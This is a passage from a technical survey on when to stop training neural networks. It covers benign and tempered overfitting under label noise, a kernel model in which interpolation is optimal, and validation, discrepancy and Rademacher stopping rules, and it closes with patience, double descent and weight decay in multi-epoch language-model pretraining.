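Training to the end without harm also requires a strong enough signal. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kou et al., 2023) studies images with two patches, one holding a class signal $\mu$ and the other Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ coordinates. With $n$ training examples, the interpolating network's error rate is near the lowest possible if $n\|\mu\|^4$ exceeds a constant times $\sigma^4d$. Below a similar threshold, its error rate exceeds the lowest possible by at least a constant. With 100 examples, 10,000 dimensions and $\sigma=1$, the signal must have length about 3, ignoring constants, while the noise patch has length about 100. Quadrupling the number of examples lowers the required signal length by a factor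 of only 1.4.

The networks of Kornowski and colleagues, which overfit in a tempered way when inputs are one-dimensional, overfit benignly when inputs lie on a high-dimensional sphere. Their theorem assumes that training comes within a constant factor of the maximum margin and that the share of flipped labels is below a fixed constant. The fraction of new inputs that the network misclassifies then falls exponentially with the dimension. Since the true label is always $+1$, the units' bias terms together push the score upwards everywhere. A new input is nearly perpendicular to every training point, so the memorised $-1$ labels have too little influence on its score to make it negative.

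Harel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* that overfitting in deep networks with binary weights is tempered, meaning it falls between these extremes. Their result covers the smallest network that fits the noisy labels and a typical network among all that fit them, but gradient descent does not necessarily find either.

### Memorising random automobiles

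All of this theory compares the interpolating network with the best possible predictor, but practitioners usually want to know whether an earlier point in the same training run would have been better. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examine this question for a range of image classifiers.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 7,000 images from CIFAR-10. The set contains 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The networks can fit the automobile labels only by memorising them. During training, the researchers tracked how many automobiles the network still misclassified and its error rate on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

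The models ranged from a convolutional network with fixed random features to residual networks with a nominal depth of 28 layers. Each had versions with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The networks trained on squared loss for 1,500 passes through the data, without data augmentation or weight decay. Most curves average about 30 runs.

As the theory of early stopping predicts, test error fell for the fixed-feature model and the smaller or shallower networks, then rose as they memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper convolutional and residual networks reached their lowest test error only after they had fitted every random label, and further training did little harm.

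Automobiles look nothing like cats or dogs, so a network could memorise them in a part of the input space that contains no test images, and the random labels would then be harmless for a trivial reason. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 additional images of cats and dogs. The deeper networks at the two larger sizes again had their lowest average test error after memorising everything. But under squared loss, the test error of some architectures rose visibly afterwards, although by less than for the shallow networks. This version is closer to ordinary label noise, and it supports the hypothesis less strongly.

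They also tried a more usual training setup, with cross-entropy (the logistic loss, for two classes), random crops and flips, and a learning rate that falls during training. They trained five networks, each with about 2.7 million parameters, on 6,144 images for up to 2,000 passes. Test error levelled off once the networks had fitted the random labels. The same happened with random labels on images of cats and dogs. Further runs with a residual network used 1,536 to 9,216 training images and up to 80% random labels. Test performance differed a lot between these settings, but in each one it stayed close to its best value until training stopped.

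If anything, these comparisons are slightly biased towards early stopping, because the lowest of many recorded test errors is partly due to luck, while the final error is a single measurement. However, the runs behind each main curve share one training set and differ only in their initial weights and the order of the images, so the confidence intervals leave out the variation between training sets. A network can also predict every training label correctly without reaching zero loss, and the squared training loss was still positive at the end.

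### A kernel for which interpolation is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová solve a simpler model exactly to show that such behaviour is possible in principle. Inputs are random vectors of length $\sqrt d$. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels follow a linear rule (the sign of a weighted sum of the features), and the rest are coin flips. They train a kernel regression on these labels by gradient flow on the squared loss, and let $n$ and $d$ go to infinity with $n/d$ fixed. Test error measures how often predictions disagree with the linear rule.

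The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by a smooth function of $x^\top x'/d$. For two different inputs this quantity is close to zero, where the function is nearly a straight line. For an input compared with itself it is 1, where the function lies above that line. The kernel thus has two parts that matter:

- a linear part of strength $\mu_1^2$, which carries the rule over to new inputs
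- an extra similarity $\mu_\star^2$ of each training input to itself, which can absorb any label but has no direct effect on predictions elsewhere.

The second part absorbs some of each label, as the weak directions do in linear regression, and also acts as a penalty on the linear part. At interpolation, predictions on new inputs match those of a ridge regression with penalty $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$, if the loss is summed over examples rather than averaged. The more capacity a kernel has to absorb labels, the more of each label it absorbs this way and the more it shrinks the linear part.

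Whether interpolation is the best stopping point then comes down to whether this built-in penalty is large enough. The correlation between a label and the weighted sum behind the rule is $a=(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{2/\pi}$. A linear function can therefore explain a share $a^2$ of the labels' variance, and the remaining $1-a^2$ acts as noise. The ideal penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, $(1-a^2)/a^2$. Setting the built-in penalty equal to it gives the threshold

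$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star}=\left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1\right]^{-1/2}.$$

With 10% random labels, $a^2$ is 0.516, so the ideal penalty is $0.484/0.516=0.94$ and the threshold ratio is 1.03. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová express the ratio as an angle, $\arctan(\mu_1/\mu_\star)$, which is $0.255\pi$, or 46 degrees, at this threshold. Above the threshold the penalty is too small, and late training fits noise. Below it the penalty is too large, so training improves the predictions all the way to interpolation, but the final predictions are worse than those of a kernel at the threshold.

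The threshold does not depend on $n/d$ because the ideal penalty compares the noise in one label with the strength of the rule in one direction, and extra examples change neither. The proof makes this precise. In a direction where the inputs have eigenvalue $s$, the amount of variance per unit of signal at the end of training is proportional to

$$\frac{s+b_c}{s+b},$$

where $b$ is the built-in penalty and $b_c$ the ideal one. If $b$ is smaller than $b_c$, this ratio is largest for small eigenvalues. Gradient flow learns those directions last, so the final stretch of training adds mostly noise. If $b$ is larger, the last directions to be learned are the cleanest. The ratio $n/d$ changes which eigenvalues occur but not the direction of this trend. The size of the initial weights does not move the threshold either.

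The formulas give the following test errors for 10% random labels and 1.5 examples per dimension.

| $\mu_1/\mu_\star$ | Angle | Best stopping point | Test error at interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | $0.15\pi$ | Interpolation | 25.4% |
| 1.03 | $0.255\pi$ | Interpolation | 24.6% |
| 3.08 | $0.40\pi$ | Earlier | 26.8% |

No kernel in the family has an error below 24.6% at any stopping time. If the initial weights are zero, stopping at the right moment with the kernel in the last row brings the error almost down to that value, so interpolation raises the error by about two percentage points.

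The harm is often smaller. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map it for an angle of $\pi/5$, where interpolation is optimal as long as at most 26.3% of the labels are random. With more random labels, training to the end does some harm, but the contours on their map run from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, a difference that a practitioner would hardly notice.

Training can stop at the optimal point and still produce a poor classifier. An error of 24.6% is high for a rule that a linear model can express, and a larger sample does not reduce it if the ratio $n/d$ stays fixed. Ten examples per dimension would lower it to 9.9%. A Gaussian kernel of suitable width is exactly at the threshold in this regime, but Gaussian kernels overfit catastrophically if $n$ grows while the dimension stays fixed.

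The result also assumes that the rule is equally likely to point in any direction. Under that assumption the ridge filter is best, and a kernel at the threshold reproduces it at interpolation. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová acknowledge that if the rule lay mostly along the strong directions of the data, another filter would be better and the threshold could move. They also tested Gaussian kernels of several widths on 3,072 CIFAR-10 images. Some widths benefited from early stopping and others hardly did, but those that hardly did were not always the most accurate.

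The model's result may not carry over to deep networks, because its kernel is fixed, whereas a deep network builds its own features during training. Nobody has shown that training these features gives the same balance between learning the rule and absorbing noise. In their analysis of two-layer networks, described in the previous section, Montanari and Urbani found that late training damages the learned features.

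### Earlier experiments that point the other way

Before this work, most researchers assumed that early stopping is important when labels are noisy, and this view had good experimental support. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) calls early stopping crucial in that setting.

Mallinar and colleagues trained wide residual networks to interpolation on a version of CIFAR-10 with two classes, animals and vehicles, after flipping some of the training labels. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and persisted as the sample grew. They also compared interpolation with stopping at the best time on photographs of house numbers showing 0 or 1. The test error of the stopped networks approached zero as the sample grew, even with considerable noise. The fully trained networks settled at an error that rose about one for one with the share of flipped labels,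 a far larger increase than tenths of a percentage point.

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) trained an 18-layer residual network for 200 passes on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 with 10% to 60% of the labels flipped. At every noise level, validation accuracy rose and then fell sharply. They also varied the width of another residual network at 20% noise. Wider networks reached about the same best accuracy during training but a higher final accuracy, so they benefited less from stopping early. Some of these runs showed epoch-wise double descent, in which accuracy falls and then recovers.

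The effect of width fits the claim that larger networks need early stopping less, but size does not seem to be the whole explanation. The 18-layer network still lost accuracy late in training, although it has about 11 million parameters for 50,000 images, or roughly 220 per image, which is more than any network in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's main experiment. The studies also differ in the number of classes, the sample size and where the noise was placed. Wen and colleagues and Mallinar and colleagues both flipped labels throughout the classes on which they tested. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's experiments, the design with noise inside the test classes was also the one in which some networks kept a visible gap.

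Sample size may also matter. With only a few thousand photographs of cats and dogs, a network may still be improving on the real task while it memorises the random labels, and that improvement could mask the harm from memorising. A network with more data would learn the task sooner, so the harm would be visible. The runs with up to 9,216 images show no sign of this, but 9,216 is well short of 50,000.

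All the recent results in favour of full training concern predicted labels. In the cross-entropy runs, the training loss kept falling long after the networks had classified every example correctly, so they were growing more confident. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report the test error but not the test loss or the calibration. The error rate can stay flat while the predicted probabilities get steadily worse, as in the logistic regression results of Wu and colleagues (2025). Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs with some wrong or ambiguous labels. They trained it for 500 passes instead of the usual 90, and its validation loss was lowest in the middle of training.

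## How can the stopping point be chosen from data?

No one can apply the oracle rules from earlier sections directly, because each depends on something unknown, such as the smoothness of the target or the length of the ideal weight vector. The schedules behind the consistency proofs do not need this knowledge, but they do not give a good number of updates for a particular dataset. Averyanov and Celisse (2020), in *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels*, consider stopping as soon as the squared bias is no larger than the variance. The risk at that time is at most twice the lowest risk on the path, but computing the bias requires the true function, which is also unknown.

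### Held-out validation

The usual solution is to set aside $k$ labelled examples, called the validation set, train on the rest, and keep the iterate that does best on the validation set. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the cost of choosing this way is easy to bound. Gradient descent never uses the held-out examples, so for each iterate $W_i$ the held-out risk $\widetilde R(W_i)$ is an average of $k$ independent losses with mean $R(W_i)$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

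$$\Pr\left(|\widetilde R(W_i)-R(W_i)|>\varepsilon\right)\le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $T$ iterates, the probability that at least one estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Te^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is accurate to within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2k}} .$$

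With 10,000 held-out examples, 100,000 iterates and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.028. The chosen iterate has the lowest held-out risk, so its population risk is within $2\varepsilon$, or 0.055, of the lowest on the path. The error bound for a single model would be 0.014, so choosing among 100,000 iterates only doubles it, and choosing among a billion would raise it to 0.035. These figures are pessimistic because the calculation treats the iterates as unrelated, although neighbouring ones make almost the same predictions.

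The bound does not cover the logistic loss directly, because that loss has no upper limit. Keeping the modelled probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 caps the loss at 4.6 and adds at most about 0.01 to any single loss, but also raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.028 to 0.13. The Brier score is a better option for probabilities. It is the squared gap between the modelled probability and the label, which is coded as 0 or 1. Its expected value is the calibration error plus a constant that depends only on the label noise, so the iterate with the lowest expected Brier score is also the best calibrated in the strict sense.

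Vardasbi, de Rijke and Dehghani (2022), in *Intersection of Parallels as an Early Stopping Criterion*, warn that a validation set with noisy labels may be a poor guide to accuracy on correct ones. When every label has the same chance $q$ of being flipped, the noise doesn't change how classifiers rank in expected accuracy, but it multiplies the differences between them by $1-2q$. At $q=0.2$, detecting the same difference in true accuracy takes about 2.8 times as many held-out examples as with clean labels. If some classes or inputs have noisier labels than others, the ranking can change.

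Validation removes the need for a schedule that fixes the iteration budget. Ji and colleagues prove that some iterate among the first $t$ comes close to the Bayes risk, where $t$ must grow more slowly than the sample size. With a validation set, training can continue past that point. The chosen iterate is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best one, and $\varepsilon$ goes to zero as long as the logarithm of the number of iterates, $\ln T$, grows more slowly than the number of held-out examples, $k$. With half a million held-out examples and $10^{60}$ iterates, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.012. The network then only has to be wide enough to keep the linearisation accurate up to the good iterate, because validation measures how well later iterates perform even if the linear theory no longer describes them.

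The proof still guarantees a good iterate only if the width is enormous and the temperature and step size match it. Trying 20 widths and validating every iterate of each run raises $\varepsilon$ only from 0.028 to 0.030 in the first example, but it does not help if all 20 widths are too small for the theorem. Validation also compares iterates only with each other. A held-out error rate of 25% could be the Bayes risk or five times the Bayes risk, and adding more held-out examples cannot show which.

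Held-out examples also can't be used for training. Vardasbi and colleagues note that a small validation set gives unreliable estimates, while a large one leaves less data to learn from. This trade-off has motivated stopping rules that use the whole sample for training.

### Rules based on the noise level

Raskutti and colleagues stop when an estimate of the variance overtakes a bound on the bias. Write $s$ for the training time and $\hat\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix divided by $n$. For a target of size at most 1 in the kernel's function space, their rule is equivalent to taking the last update before

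$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\min\{1,\,s\hat\lambda_i\}\;>\;\frac{1}{4e^2s}.$$

The left-hand side has the same form as the variance in Yang and Li's equation. The rule requires the kernel, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a good upper bound on the size of the target; Averyanov and Celisse object to the need for this bound. The labels affect the stopping time only through the estimate of $\sigma^2$, so the rule gives easy and hard targets the same training time.

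In their simulations, the rule had a lower average error than two alternatives once there were more than 50 examples. Each test used up to 300 noisy observations of a tent-shaped function and was repeated 10,000 times. One alternative was validation, weakened by holding out half the data and stopping the first time the held-out error rose. The other stopped when Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) first rose. SURE is the mean squared residual plus $2\sigma^2/n$ for every effective parameter.

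The discrepancy principle, which comes from the theory of inverse problems, compares the residuals directly with the noise. It stops at the first update for which

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(y_i-f_t(x_i)\right)^2\le\sigma^2 .$$

The true function would leave residuals of about this size, so a closer fit must include some noise. The rule requires $\sigma^2$ but not the size or smoothness of the target.

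This rule can fail because the average squared noise in one sample differs from $\sigma^2$. In the earlier three-direction example, with 100 examples and a noise variance of 4, the average squared noise has a standard deviation of 0.57. In about 40% of samples, even the least-squares fit leaves a mean squared residual above 4, so the rule would never stop training. Averyanov and Celisse therefore leave out the directions that the model cannot fit. With three directions left, the threshold falls to $3\sigma^2/n=0.12$, and the rule always stops training.

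The table applies these rules to the example. For the discrepancy principle and SURE, it uses the average curve over many samples.

| Rule | Updates | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Best stopping time | 25 | 0.077 |
| Kernel eigenvalues, as published | 4 | 0.116 |
| Kernel eigenvalues, without the factor $4e^2$ | 64 | 0.086 |
| Discrepancy principle, three directions | 7 | 0.101 |
| SURE | 25 | 0.077 |
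| No stopping | No limit | 0.120 |

The factor $4e^2$ comes from the proof and does not affect the rate of convergence, but here it makes the difference between stopping after 4 updates and after 64. SURE does best because its expected value equals the risk at the training inputs. Its estimate from a single sample can still be far from that risk, and Raskutti and colleagues knew of no guarantee for it.

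With a richer kernel, leaving out directions no longer helps, because the model can fit all of them. Averyanov and Celisse found that the stopping time of the plain discrepancy principle varied widely across 200 simulated samples of 200 examples each. Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, explain that the expected size of the residuals cannot be estimated from the residuals more accurately than order $n^{-1/2}$, while the errors of the best methods shrink faster. To fix this, the residual in each direction and the corresponding noise level are weighted by that direction's eigenvalue raised to a power $\alpha$, which reduces the influence of directions that contain almost pure noise. For eigenvalues that fall as $i^{-\beta}$, Averyanov and Celisse obtain the optimal rate with $\alpha$ between $1/(\beta+1)$ and $1/\beta$.

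Nguyen and Mücke use several degrees of smoothing at once and stop only when the residuals pass the test at every one. They prove that this reaches the optimal rate without knowledge of the target's smoothness, including for two-layer networks with smooth units in the NTK regime. Their algorithm also chooses the width. It tries larger and larger networks until

$$\frac{\tilde c\,(\ln n)^8}{m}\le\frac{\widehat{\mathcal N}}{n},$$

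where $\widehat{\mathcal N}$ is the effective number of parameters at the stopping time and $\tilde c$ a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. This is the only rule here that addresses the width condition, but the power of the logarithm is a serious obstacle. The search covers widths up to $n$, and $\widehat{\mathcal N}$ cannot exceed $n$. With $\tilde c=1$, no width in the search can meet the condition until the sample has about $2\times10^{11}$ examples. The experiments used kernel models on samples of about 1,000, where the rule stopped less prematurely than an earlier smoothed rule. They did not include a neural network.

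Training on one example at a time complicates the choice further, because picking examples at random keeps the residuals larger. In *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) prove that stopping once the root-mean-square residual is at most $C$ times the noise level gives an optimal rate for linear problems. $C$ must exceed 1 by a margin that grows with the step size, up to a third at the largest step size the theorem allows. When $C$ was barely above 1, some of their simulated runs stopped much later or not at all.

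All of these rules are for squared loss. For logistic loss, the noise level would correspond to the Bayes risk, which is usually unknown.

### A rule based on Rademacher complexity

Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-dependent Early Stopping Rule using Rademacher Complexity with L1-norm*, avoid the noise level by minimising an upper bound on the population risk of a linear model with weights $a$:

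$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|y_i-a^\top x_i|+\frac{2C\|a\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $C$ bounds the length of the inputs. Gradient flow starts at zero, so $\|a\|$ is the distance from initialisation, and the second term has the same form as the generalisation term $\rho B/\sqrt n$ for networks. The first term falls during training and the second grows. Because gradient flow on a linear model has an exact solution, one can calculate where the sum stops falling without training at all. A rough version is

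$$t\approx\frac1{\lambda_1}\ln\frac{\Gamma}{\Omega},$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between inputs. $\Gamma$ measures how fast the leading directions reduce the training error at the start, and $\Omega$ how fast the second term grows, less the help from the weak directions.

Hoang and colleagues tested the rule on the last layer of a small network with frozen hidden layers, using 10,000 MNIST images. For telling 3 from 5, the rule gave 342 updates, while the test loss was lowest at 356. For telling 0 from 1, it gave 415, and the test loss was lowest at 418. The agreement is close, but stopping at the chosen time lowered the test loss only slightly compared with unlimited training, from 0.1172 to 0.1166 in the first task and from 0.0590 to 0.0582 in the second.

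The rule also fails when the model has more parameters than examples, which is where early stopping matters most. The bound then starts rising almost immediately, so the rule stops training near the start.

For overparameterised networks, the alternatives are mostly heuristic. Vardasbi and colleagues train two copies from different random starts and stop when their final-layer weights, corrected for differences in the hidden layers, begin to point in the same direction. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) stop at the epoch (pass through the data) where the network's predictions on its own training examples change least. In their experiments, this epoch tended to come just before the network fitted many wrong labels. Both groups report good results on noisy image data, but Nguyen and Mücke note that the second method has no theoretical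 guarantee.

### Patience and double descent

Many people stop training once the validation score has not improved for a set number of checks, called the patience, and keep the iterate with the best score. This saves computation but loses the guarantee above, which covers only the iterates that training has produced. In epoch-wise double descent, where the test error falls again after rising, a patience rule can miss a better second minimum.

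Heckel and Yilmaz (2021), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, attribute this pattern to parts of a model learning at different speeds. Each part has its own bias-variance trade-off curve, with its own best stopping time, and the total risk is the sum of these curves.

A linear problem with 1,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1 shows the effect. Suppose 100 directions have eigenvalue 1 and small true components, each contributing 0.001 to the initial risk. Another direction has eigenvalue 0.001 and a large true component, which contributes 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the bias-variance formula gives the following excess risks.

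| Updates | 100 fast directions | Slow direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 70 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.198 |
| 3,470 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 46,000 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |

With one check per update and a patience of ten, training ends at update 17 and returns the iterate from update 7, whose excess risk is about 50% higher than the later minimum. The patience would have to exceed about 3,460 updates to get past the hump. No fixed patience is safe for all problems, since a slower direction would make the hump longer. Averyanov and Celisse point out that every rule that stops based on the evidence so far has the same problem, because the bias may drop suddenly just after the rule stops training.

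One way around this is to train for the whole budget, save the iterates and choose among them at the end. Heckel and Yilmaz go further and give each part its own step size, so that all the curves reach their minimum together. In the example, step sizes of 0.094 for the fast directions and 483 for the slow one bring every direction to its best point after seven updates. The excess risk is then 0.051, half the lowest value possible with a single step size. The exact step sizes depend on the unknown true components, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning them like any other setting.

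They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with 20% random labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the others, and using a smaller step size for that layer removed the second descent and lowered the minimum test error. In an 18-layer residual network, they removed the second descent by cutting the step size of the later layers from 0.1 to 0.0001 after a few epochs. Their theorem covers only very wide two-layer networks near initialisation, and it bounds the risk by a sum of such curves without showing that the risk follows them. For the deeper networks, the main evidence for their explanation is that changing the step sizes removed the second descent.

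### Current practice in language models

Most of the recent evidence on stopping comes from language models trained several times over the same text. When a model trains on each text only once, its training loss is measured on new text, so overfitting is a minor concern. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no benefit from weight decay in a single pass over 96 billion tokens (word fragments). However, *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeating a fixed body of text soon stops helping standard next-token prediction models and then harms them.

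Researchers now usually treat the number of epochs as one of several settings and compare whole runs on held-out text. One reason is that many runs lower the step size on a schedule set by their planned length, so the model halfway through a 16-epoch run differs from the model at the end of an 8-epoch run. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) keeps the step size constant, which makes saved models from the same run easier to compare. Its data-size experiments train a model with 85 million parameters for 11 to 101 epochs without weight decay and measure its loss on 10 million held-out tokens.

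Weight decay provides much of the regularisation that early stopping would otherwise provide. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every update, where $\lambda$ is now the weight-decay coefficient. With a step size of 0.001, 45% of an early change to the weights remains after 8,000 updates at the common default $\lambda=0.1$, and practically nothing remains at $\lambda=1.6$. Strong decay therefore limits how much change can accumulate in the weights, however long training lasts. A stopping radius has a similar effect, except that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their initial values.

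The experiments agree that more repetition calls for more decay:

- *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the default of 0.1 did not prevent overfitting over many epochs, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value it tried.
- In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best value rose with the number of epochs, reaching 1.6 for a model with 30 million parameters.
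- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found best values of 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters trained for 16 epochs and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion trained for 8.

Stronger decay also raised the best number of epochs in the last of these studies, so the two settings have to be tuned together. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tuned both, along with the step size, on 100 million tokens and obtained a much lower loss than by fixing the decay at 0.1 and tuning only the number of epochs. Stopping at the right time was a poor substitute for a well-tuned penalty. This fits Stark and Steinberger's result for linear regression, where a large enough ridge penalty removes any benefit from early stopping, although training a deep network with AdamW differs greatly from their setting.

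Batch size also interacts with stopping. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tuned batch size together with the number of epochs and found the lowest validation loss at smaller batches than usual, probably because the noise in small-batch gradients acts as a regulariser.

Strong decay makes it risky to judge a run early. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, training and validation loss both fell much more slowly at first with high decay than with low decay, then dropped rapidly near the end and finished lower. Stopping the run that was behind partway through would have meant keeping the worse model.
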